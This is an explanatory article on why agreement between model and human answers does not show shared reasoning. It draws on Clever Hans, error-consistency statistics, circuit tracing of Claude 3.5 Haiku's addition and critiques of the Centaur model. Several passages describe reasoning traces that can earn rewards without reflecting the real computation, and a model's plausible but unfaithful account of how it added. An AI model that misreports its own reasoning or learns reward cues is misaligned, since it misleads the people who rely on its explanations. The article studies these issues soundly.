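# Anthropomorphism in interpreting machine-learning models: why matching human answers does not show matching reasons

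## What it means to give the same answer for the same reason

Anthropomorphism, in the study of machine learning, means attributing human reasons, concepts or mental states to a model without sufficient evidence. It usually starts when a model gives the same answers as people and an observer concludes that it reached them the same way. The observer may be right, but the matching answers don't show it, because very different processes can produce the same answer. Psychologists studying animals, whose standard example is a horse, ran into this problem well before anyone built an electronic computer.

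Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin. The horse seemed able to add, read, spell and work out dates, and he tapped his answers with a hoof. Fraud looked unlikely because Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and in September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no sign of tricks. That autumn the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran controlled tests, which he published in German in 1907. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English edition, describes how he alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. Hans tapped the numeral on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. To test addition, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could have known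 the sum. He got 3 of 31 problems right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the result.

Hans was getting the answers from the people around him, and tests with blinders showed that he did it by sight. He was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 2 of the 35 in which he could not. Earlier tests had suggested that he didn't need to see anyone, but the blinders were too small, and von Osten counted as unseen 39 of 108 trials in which nobody could tell whether the horse had peered round them. The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up very slightly without knowing it, and Hans stopped.

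Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. In von Osten's courtyard the right answer and the head movement had always occurred together, so an observer could not have learned from any number of successful shows which one the horse was following. When Pfungst separated them, Hans followed the movement. Pfungst also explained why the hoof sometimes stopped in mid-air, as if Hans had caught himself about to miscount. Admirers had taken this for a sign of thought, but it happened when the signal to stop came a fraction of a second late.

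Comparative psychology already had a rule for such cases, now called Morgan's canon. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it fairly. The canon puts the burden of proof on the higher explanation but does not forbid it. Morgan allowed it wherever independent evidence shows that the animal has the higher process, and he denied that the simplest explanation is always the true one. He illustrated the underlying difficulty with a chronometer that can reason but can never open another timepiece. It would explain every moving hand by a mainspring and a balance wheel, the only works it knows, and it would be wrong about a kitchen clock that runs on weights and a pendulum, even though the two may show exactly the same time.

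Machine-learning researchers call it a "Clever Hans effect" when a model scores well by using a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in its data. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, cites two medical cases. Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 classifiers did no worse. Liu and colleagues classified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent segments of recordings, so the signal did not come from what the patients said.

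### Models, rationales and explanations

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Developers train it on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Nobody writes in rules for arithmetic or refunds. Whatever procedure the model uses came from training, and it is stored in those numbers in a form that nobody can read directly.

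Many recent models go through a further stage of training, which Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe briefly in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Developers fine-tune the model on selected examples of step-by-step reasoning, then reward it for answers that can be checked automatically. The trained model writes a reasoning trace, a stretch of text before its final answer. It can earn the reward for a correct answer even if the trace does not describe how it reached that answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) compares this with the case of the horse, arguing that a system may learn the cue that earns the reward instead of what its trainers intended, and so get better at producing the visible signs of reasoning while its computation stays as hidden as before. This argument is about what training permits, and experiments are needed to find out how often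 it happens.

A rationale is a stated reason for an answer. A person can write one and give it to a model along with a case, or a model can write one to explain its own answer. The intended meaning of a rationale is its author's claim that certain facts decide the answer in a certain way. The model's interpretation is how the text actually affects the model's answer. This interpretation can differ from the intended meaning without anyone noticing.

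Output match is agreement between a model and people on a set of test items. Two other terms apply to explanations of a model's answers. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. Neither guarantees the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP stands for natural language processing), and the field has largely adopted it. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasons. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst outcome, since the judge would be better off with no explanation.

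A faithful explanation is also not necessarily a good argument. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that treats how a model solves a task as independent of how one ought to solve it. If a model counts keywords, "I counted keywords" is a faithful explanation of its answer but a poor argument for it. For the same reason, human approval cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could see whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They add that faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out.

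Their paper also makes explicit an assumption behind many tests of explanations, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It is reasonable to expect the same process to give the same result on the same input. Inferring the same process from the same predictions repeats the courtyard mistake, and a small invented example shows how completely that inference can fail.

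### Three readers at a refund desk

A shop refunds items that arrive damaged. Each case sent to the refund desk contains a record of what happened and a one-line rationale by the employee who looked into it. In one case, according to the record, a lamp arrived with a cracked base. The rationale is "The lamp arrived damaged." In another, a kettle arrived intact but the customer changed their mind, and the rationale is "The customer no longer wants it." The shop refunds the lamp but not the kettle.

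Three readers, who could be people or programs, decide these cases:

- Reader A works out what the rationale means and grants a refund if it means that the item arrived damaged.
- Reader B looks for the word "damaged" in the rationale and grants a refund if it is there.
- Reader C ignores the rationale and grants a refund if the record shows damage on arrival.

Reader A answers by whether the rationale means that the item arrived damaged, reader B by whether the word "damaged" appears in the rationale, and reader C by whether the record shows damage on arrival. A case is ordinary if these three conditions are all true or all false. In an ordinary case, the three readers must agree with one another and with the shop, so even ten thousand more ordinary cases would not help anyone work out which reader was at the desk. Only a case in which at least one condition differs from the others can help.

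### Three claims and the evidence for each

People who see a model agree with human answers tend to slide between three claims. One is that the model gives the human answer. Another is that it relies on the same facts as the people did. The last is that it understands the stated reason as its author meant it. The refund desk keeps them separate:

| | Gives the shop's answer in ordinary cases | Relies on the item's condition on arrival | Uses the rationale as its author meant it |
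|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | Yes | Yes, as the rationale reports it | Yes |
| Reader B | Yes | No | No |
| Reader C | Yes | Yes, from the record | No |

One can easily test whether a model gives the same answers as people by collecting cases and counting how often the model's answers match people's. The result holds for cases like the ones in the test, which is enough for many practical purposes. A shop that will only see ordinary cases, for example, could employ any of the three readers.

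To show that a model relies on the same facts as a person, someone has to change those facts and see whether the answer changes. If the answer depends on the item's condition, changing only the condition should change the answer, and changing something that merely tends to accompany damage should not. Covering the lungs in an X-ray is a test of this kind, as was Pfungst's delayed nod. A larger sample of unaltered cases can't replace such a test, because in ordinary refunds damage and the things that accompany it usually appear together, so a model relying on either would usually give the same answer.

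The claim about understanding needs still more evidence, as reader C shows. C relies on the fact the employee cared about and would pass any test that altered the item's condition in the record, yet the rationale plays no part in C's decisions. So we first have to show that the rationale affects the answer at all when the record is held fixed. Then we have to show that the effect depends on the rationale's meaning. A new sentence with the same meaning should have the same effect, and a sentence that keeps the key word but reverses the meaning should have the opposite effect. Reader B fails at this second step. Passing these tests is evidence only about the kinds of wording tried, though evidence from inside the model can strengthen it.

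Here, saying that a model "understands" means only that its interpretation matches the intended meaning over a wide range of cases. It does not imply anything about consciousness or feeling. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recommend the same caution more broadly. They distinguish what a model can visibly do from the capacities that might underlie it, and ask for separate evidence for each capacity. They find too little evidence to attribute human-like understanding to current models, but leave open the possibility that some systems have their own form of understanding.

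### Anthropomorphism as a research assumption

Someone who watches reader B approve the lamp and reports that B accepted the employee's reason has anthropomorphized B. This mistake is easy to make, even with technical training. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, a position paper from the year's main computational linguistics conference, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) measured how common it is in researchers' own writing (an LLM is a large language model). They hid the name of the system in a sentence and used a separate language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap more naturally than "it". They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if a human pronoun was the better fit in at least one sentence. Among 41,836 abstracts in the field's main archive, the anthropomorphic share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Papers on interpretability,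 which studies what goes on inside models, had some of the highest rates.

A pronoun test measures wording, and loose wording can be harmless. Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned with the assumptions underneath, and they describe five, one for each stage of a model's life:

- In training, that human-like methods work best for models.
- In alignment, the effort to make models safe and helpful, that a model should reason explicitly about human values.
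- In evaluation, that tests of human ability are the right way to measure a model's.
- In explaining behaviour, that human-like output calls for human-like judgements and intentions.
- In the design of products, that talking to a model resembles talking to a person.

Each of these assumptions affects what researchers try. If reasoning means reasoning in words, the way to improve it is to have the model write out more steps. Hao and colleagues dropped that assumption and fed the model's internal state back in as its next input, without converting it to words. If an exam measures ability, a high mark settles whether a model has that ability. McCoy and colleagues instead reasoned from the task of predicting the next word, which models are trained to do, and predicted that models would be sensitive to how probable a task or text is. They found failures that fit this prediction even in o1, an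 early reasoning model from OpenAI. People who write exams for humans have little reason to test for this sensitivity.

These examples show that alternatives to human analogies exist and sometimes work. They are weaker evidence that the analogies have held the field back, and Ibrahim and Cheng do not want to abolish them. Asking a model to work step by step was an idea borrowed from people, and it raised performance a good deal. Ibrahim and Cheng recommend keeping both kinds of thinking because, in their view, researchers have relied too heavily on human analogies.

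The opposite error is to deny that a system has an ability because it fails, or succeeds, in an unhuman way. Millière and Rathkopf call this anthropocentric bias. An observer would make this error by concluding that reader C cannot judge refunds because C never looks at the rationale. Millière and Rathkopf point out that performance can be good without competence, as when a student passes by cheating, or poor despite it, as when a student who knows the material panics and fails. They argue that researchers who study models are alert to the first possibility but tend to forget the second.

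Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had not. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given.

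## How different computations produce the same answers

Other readers besides the three at the refund desk could pass its ordinary cases. Each of the three conditions that A, B and C check can be true or false, so there are eight kinds of case. A rule for the desk must answer yes or no for each kind, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. In ordinary cases, the conditions are either all true or all false. These cases fix two of the eight answers and leave the other six open, so 2⁶, or 64, rules give the shop's answer in every ordinary case.

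An exam of a thousand questions samples very few of the inputs a language model can receive. Many functions (a function here is a complete assignment of answers to inputs) agree on those thousand questions and differ elsewhere. Training does not single out the function people compute. It lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired outputs, and two models with the same outputs have the same loss whatever happens inside them. The training method finds some solutions more readily than others, but there is no general reason why the solution it finds most readily should be the one people use. Agreement on a test therefore does not show whether the model computes the same function as people.

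More tests help if the candidate rules give different answers to them. Each new kind of case at the refund desk settles one more answer and halves the number of rules left. If the rationale is "The lamp reached the customer broken" and the record confirms it, readers A and C grant the refund and reader B refuses. If an employee mixes up two parcels and writes "arrived damaged" about an intact kettle, A and B grant a refund and C refuses. These two cases are enough to tell the three readers apart. Ordinary cases with new customers, products and prices would make the test look more varied without helping to distinguish the readers.

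Vision researchers test people and models on unusual pictures because ordinary photographs can leave few differences to study. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) reported that people and models both scored around 96% on ordinary photographs. They also used line drawings, silhouettes and "cue conflict" images, which give one object the surface texture of another.

Testing a system on every possible input would show what it outputs for each one, but not how it computes those outputs. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two standard sorting methods that always return the same sorted list. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Quicksort picks one item, puts smaller items before it and larger items after it, and repeats this within each part.

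### Comparing errors instead of scores

Two systems that are nearly always right will agree on nearly everything, so Geirhos and colleagues compared mistakes. Their measure, error consistency, counts two systems as agreeing on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. It then corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare two people's ratings:

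κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on a share p₁p₂ of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Expected agreement is the sum of these. For two systems at 90% accuracy it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they in fact agree on 82% of the items, kappa is 0. If they agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. On a test of 100 questions each system makes ten errors, and kappa depends on how many of those errors they share:

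| Errors in common (of 10 each) | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

An agreement of 90% sounds impressive, but at this accuracy it means that the systems share only half of their errors.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved that if two systems are equally accurate, and one copies some of its results from the other and produces the rest independently, kappa equals the share it copies. A kappa of 0.44 therefore corresponds to copying 44% of the results. Kappa is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. If one system is 90% accurate and another is 60% accurate, they must disagree on at least 30% of the items, and their kappa cannot exceed 0.29 even if the weaker system repeats every error of the stronger one. If exactly one system is perfect, kappa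 is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional neural networks, then the standard type of image classifier, and with CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. On cue-conflict images, the kappa between people averaged 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S. The kappa between the two networks was 0.711. The researchers concluded that people and these networks very probably used different strategies.

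Klein and colleagues later reanalysed a larger comparison of people with 52 models. The gap between people and machines held up, but many differences between models did not, because kappa is noisy. Even with 400 trials, its margin of uncertainty can span about 0.2. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%, so that there are enough errors to compare.

A low kappa is evidence of different strategies only if each system would agree much better with itself than with the other. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), which tests how well vision-language models follow paths in pictures, gives an idea of what to expect.

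Across six models, the kappa between repeated runs of the same model on the same 300 images ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. A model's wording is partly random, so even runs of an identical mechanism do not reach a kappa of 1.

A high kappa does not prove a shared mechanism either. Suppose that in ten of 100 otherwise ordinary refund cases, an employee has written "arrived damaged" about an intact item. Readers A and B both wrongly refund those ten, so their kappa is 1, although A works out what the sentence means and B looks for a word. Reader C makes no errors, so C's kappa with each of them is 0. A and B share their errors because the employee made a mistake, so the errors don't show how either of them reads.

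Real tests, too, contain items that most systems will get wrong whatever their methods, such as blurred photographs. Kappa also does not take into account which wrong answer each system gave, so calling a cat a dog counts the same as calling it a lorry. Training on human data is another source of shared errors, most directly in models such as Centaur, which researchers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

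### How a model adds 36 and 59

Error patterns are indirect evidence, but researchers can sometimes examine the computation itself. A section of Anthropic's March 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines how the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. The researchers split the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to accompany some recognisable property of the text, and traced how these features affect one another.

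For 36 + 59, researchers found that the model uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computes the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. This step works like a lookup in a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also know by heart. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

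The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the computation behind that answer and found the same rough-size and last-digit features as before, so the explanation was plausible but not faithful to the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide.

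Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation and that some of its findings may be artefacts of the tools. The researchers therefore tested part of their account by changing features directly. In one test, the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active during this prediction. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit feature, even in text that looks nothing like a sum.

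A newer study suggests that a model can make a familiar human mistake through a different computation. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. The model's wrong digits were often off by one, like those of a pupil who forgets to carry. In school arithmetic a carry is always a whole number, but Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds a continuous estimate of the carry from the columns to the right and then rounds it down.

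Wen and colleagues give the example 123 + 392 + 136. The units add up to 11 and the tens to 14, so the amount reaching the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. A slightly wrong estimate of this amount would still give the right carry. But if the true amount were 0.98, overestimating it by 0.03 would turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1. Errors should therefore be most common when the amount is close to a whole number, which is what they found. A pupil who occasionally forgot to carry would be as likely to do so at 1.51 as at 1.02. A researcher could tell the pupil from the model by looking at a few thousand wrong digits, but not from just one. The study's evidence about the model's internals is weaker than Anthropic's, because it rests mainly on quantities that the researchers could read out of the last layer, which the model may not use.

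### Identical pictures from different networks

Language models always have untested inputs, so we can never be sure that two of them compute the same function. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns that point's colour, so the whole picture shows the network's output for every input.

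Kumar and colleagues started with a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the software made new ones by altering the networks that generated them. They then trained a second network, with the same layout of neurons but random initial connection strengths (weights), to reproduce the skull in the conventional way. Its picture was effectively identical.

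The researchers also drew each neuron's activity as a picture, and the pictures from the two networks looked very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the later layers, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. The trained network showed no such symmetry until its output layer. The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made the skull wink. Changing a weight in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to anything recognisable.

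Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network handles a single regularity, such as symmetry, in disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that ought to be independent. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent in everything one observes and still respond differently to an intervention. Interventions can therefore narrow the choice of representation when further observation cannot.

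To check whether the trained network had hidden order that they had missed by looking at single neurons instead of combinations of them, the researchers changed many weights together in random directions. The contrast remained. A bigger limitation is that these are toy networks, and Kumar and colleagues only hypothesise that large models have the same problem. A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), adds a second term to the loss to encourage the more orderly kind of organisation, on the grounds that a low loss does not reliably produce it.

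The evidence from language models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it gave the right answer in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. They infer that the model used different internal methods for the two sums, but a single method that works less well in some contexts would also explain the result.

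Evidence supports the single-method explanation in some newer models. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. They identified the neurons that mattered most in each format and found a small group that mattered in all three. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one (an interchange intervention). This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

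Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures came from shared neurons in the wrong state, not from separate circuits for each format. This is evidence against fracture in this kind of arithmetic, but the copied activity came from a successful run of the same calculation, so it may already have contained the answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the last stage of the computation, where the formats converge, than about how the model gets from a word problem to that stage.

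### People and models making the same mistakes

Some evidence, however, points to similarities between people and models. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that both reason inconsistently about everyday situations, and in similar ways. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios from eleven categories and asked them to choose the likelier of two words to fill a blank. The blank was in the outcome in some versions and in the cause in others.

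People chose correctly 71% of the time. The model whose results best fitted theirs, gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time. Across the 22 combinations of category and version, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the strength of this model's preference for the right answer. Small changes of wording affected both people and models. When soup was on the stove and someone turned on the stove, both correctly chose "warmer". When the soup was on the table instead, both often failed to choose "colder". In a further experiment that changed only the object, 79% of people realised that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% realised that stew would.

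Studdiford and Lupyan retested a second group of 70 people on questions they had got wrong. People tended to repeat their errors, and accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, so these errors were not just lapses of attention.

Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, to find out what made the models resemble people. Some heads responded mainly to relations that matter to the answer, such as whether a painting is north or south of someone, while others responded mainly to content that should not matter, such as whether the object is a painting or a mountain. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the models' resemblance to people much more than switching off relation-sensitive or random heads. The researchers conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

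This is direct evidence about the models, although switching off the content-sensitive heads also made them less accurate, so general damage may explain some of the lost resemblance. The conclusion about people rests on similar errors, and the refund desk example shows why that kind of inference is risky. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that they could not examine the human side directly. The correlation of 0.89 is also between averages over whole categories. In the experiment that varied only the object, the correlation across individual items was 0.40.

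The resemblance also does not hold equally for all models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above people, and their results tracked human errors less closely. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found a similar partial match on other reasoning tasks. The models made the same broad types of error as people but showed weaker and less consistent order effects.

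Studdiford and Lupyan's results make it hard to argue, as critics often do, that a model is not really reasoning because it fails a trivially reworded problem. By that standard, people who are right about the coffee and wrong about the stew are not really reasoning either. Inferring sound reasoning from a correct answer is no safer, since *Wrong for the Right Reason?* (2025), an earlier abstract by the same researchers, reported that models sometimes gave correct answers for the wrong reason.

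### Competence by an unfamiliar method

The fact that Claude 3.5 Haiku does not add the way schoolchildren do does not show that it cannot add. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair conditions, and their definition does not mention human methods. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model's method must lack generality because it differs from ours, even when the model performs as well as people do.

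In an earlier version of their paper, Millière and Rathkopf contrast a model that has memorised a giant table of sums with one that has learned a general algorithm for addition. The algorithm amounts to competence, however strange it looks to us, but the table does not, because it is no use for a sum that isn't in it. The difference is easy to miss in testing. A model with a table of 10,000 entries would get full marks on any test of adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

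By this standard Haiku does fairly well. It also has a memorised table, but a small one for last digits. It combines this table with an estimate of size and uses it in contexts as different as sums and journal references. If Wen and colleagues are right, Qwen3-4B's method is also general but becomes unreliable when the carry is close to a threshold. People make mistakes in long additions too, but that doesn't mean they can't add. How widely a method works has to be measured, and its resemblance to the school method is a poor guide.

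Millière and Rathkopf would use human abilities as a guide to what to look for in a model, not as a condition the model has to meet. A critic might reply that the human method is the right standard, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf do agree that research has to start from human abilities.

The same caution applies to the two skulls. Kumar and colleagues judge the bred network to be better organised partly because changing its weights produces effects that people find meaningful, such as a wink. People had also chosen the networks it was bred from. In principle, a network could be orderly in a way that nobody recognises. Their stronger argument is that a network that represents symmetry once can reuse it to learn or draw something new, while one that represents each side separately cannot.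 This is the right kind of claim because it concerns generality, but matching one skull does not test it.

A model can also fail at a task after it has formed a general method for it. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. The network had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still spoiling its results on new problems, and those results improved only after further training removed the memorised answers. Until then, anyone who looked only at the test scores would have concluded that the network had no general method.

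Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat people on analogies between strings of letters, but Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the problems used a shuffled alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools, so the failure is not evidence about their ability to draw analogies. That may be right, but if defenders of a model can always name some other obstacle, no failure will count against it. Researchers can test this explanation by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether performance recovers.

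A model that performs a task well may still describe its method incorrectly. Haiku's ability to add does not show that its explanation of carrying the 1 is true, and people who believe such explanations will look for errors in the wrong places. Someone who thinks that Qwen3-4B forgets to carry would double-check the sums that involve the most carrying. If Wen and colleagues are right, the sums to check are those in which the columns to the right of a digit total almost exactly the amount needed for a carry.

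## Whether a model that predicts human choices uses the task instructions

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. It usually predicts these choices better than the models psychologists built for the purpose, and its creators hope it will lead to a unified theory of the human mind. Critics suspected that its predictions depended little on the tasks, and tested this by deleting parts of the text it reads.

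In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. The training data, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, with each person's session rewritten as text. In one experiment, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The text begins with the instructions: trees differ in leafiness and branchiness, one key accepts a tree and another rejects it, and the goal is to learn which trees grow best in each garden. The text then lists every trial, with the tree, the garden, the key the person pressed and the points they got.

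Centaur learned to predict each key press from all the text before it. Binz and colleagues trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each model by averaging −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, and Llama without the fine-tuning scored 0.58. The cognitive models, which are equations psychologists designed for particular kinds of task, scored 0.56. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the person's choice. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

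Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. When the story in a familiar task was changed from spaceships to magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the cognitive model 0.61 (lower is better). On logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had kept out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. They also had Centaur play a slot-machine game, feeding its own choices back to it, and it earned an average of 54.1 points, about as many as people did (52.8).

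Binz and colleagues say their model, Centaur, can "predict and simulate" human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words, and that the next step is to turn it into a unified theory of cognition. Centaur impressed some outside experts, including Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, who told The New York Times that it could do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject". The scores show only that Centaur's predictions match people's choices, while Poldrack's wording suggests that it also reaches them as people do.

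### Deleting or replacing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four experiments in which Centaur best captured human behaviour and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions and kept the record of trials.
- They removed everything except the past choices, leaving a bare list of key presses.
- They kept the record but replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever the rest of the text said.

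Liu and Ding reasoned that if Centaur understood its instructions, it should fall to about chance when the instructions were removed or when it saw only past choices, and should always choose J when the instructions told it to. But with the instructions missing or misleading, it beat the cognitive models in all four experiments and Llama in two. With only past choices, it beat the cognitive models in two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. However, they reported that Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of the three altered conditions.

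Oh and Gobet (2026) later ran similar tests on Centaur in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. Their scores for the same four experiments help in judging the argument. "Details hidden" means that they replaced what the participant saw and earned with vague phrases such as "some points", and replaced the instructions with a list of the permitted keys.

| Experiment | Full text | No instructions | Details hidden | Past choices only | Guessing | Cognitive model |
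|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting trees | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Judging from several cues | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 1.92 |
| Learning several tasks from rewards | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Slot machines with 30 options | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 3.40 | 2.76 |

In the tree experiment, the cognitive model does worse than guessing, which can happen when a model assigns high probability to wrong predictions. Given only past choices, Centaur does no better than guessing, yet it still beats the cognitive model by a wide margin. Beating the cognitive models is therefore weak evidence that Centaur has learned a clever shortcut, and guessing is a better baseline.

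Removing the instructions made no difference in the tree experiment, perhaps because the record contains most of the same information. In one trial, the participant presses J, gets 0 points, and learns that accepting the tree would have earned 50. A careful reader could work out from this that J means reject and that the aim is to earn points. The result shows that Centaur does not need the instructions to predict these choices. It cannot show that Centaur fails to understand them, because a model that understood them perfectly might do just as well without them.

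The order to output J is also a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur learned to predict what a participant would do next, not to obey the text. Suppose you read an order to press J every time, followed by a hundred trials in which the participant often pressed another key. You would understand the order and still expect the participant to keep ignoring it. Similarly, *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur is given the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking part in the experiment itself.

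If Centaur is predicting a story, as this defence holds, its failure to output J does not show that it misunderstood the instruction. But then it is misleading to say that Centaur does the task as a participant would, because participants have to act on their instructions.

### Predicting from past choices

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had already tested how well Centaur could predict participants' choices from their past ones. In the slot-machine experiment, they removed the payoffs and the explanation of the task, leaving the options, a marker between rounds and the participant's choices. In the experiment on judging from cues, they removed the cues, which are the only basis for a judgement, and left little more than a list of numbers. Even without this information, Centaur outperformed the cognitive models. In other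 experiments, they kept the task but removed the past choices, and Centaur underperformed.

Binz and colleagues had found something similar in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later. When they asked Centaur to predict each choice separately, without the earlier trials, it only matched the cognitive models. Its advantage over them in those experiments therefore came from using the participant's previous behaviour.

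The table shows how much past choices can contribute to predictions. In the slot-machine experiment, the full text improves on guessing by 3.40 − 1.82 = 1.58, and past choices alone by 3.40 − 2.62 = 0.78, about half as much. Past choices alone also give about half of the full-text improvement for learning several tasks, a quarter for judging from cues, and none for planting trees.

Whether this is a shortcut depends on what the model gets from those choices. Some of the information may be trivial, since a person who keeps pressing the same key will probably press it again. But past choices also reveal a person's tendencies, such as an aversion to risky gambles, and a psychologist would use that information too. The cognitive models were at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the participants in an experiment. Some of Centaur's lead may come from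 adapting to individuals, which is a reasonable way to predict people but doesn't require a better account of how they decide.

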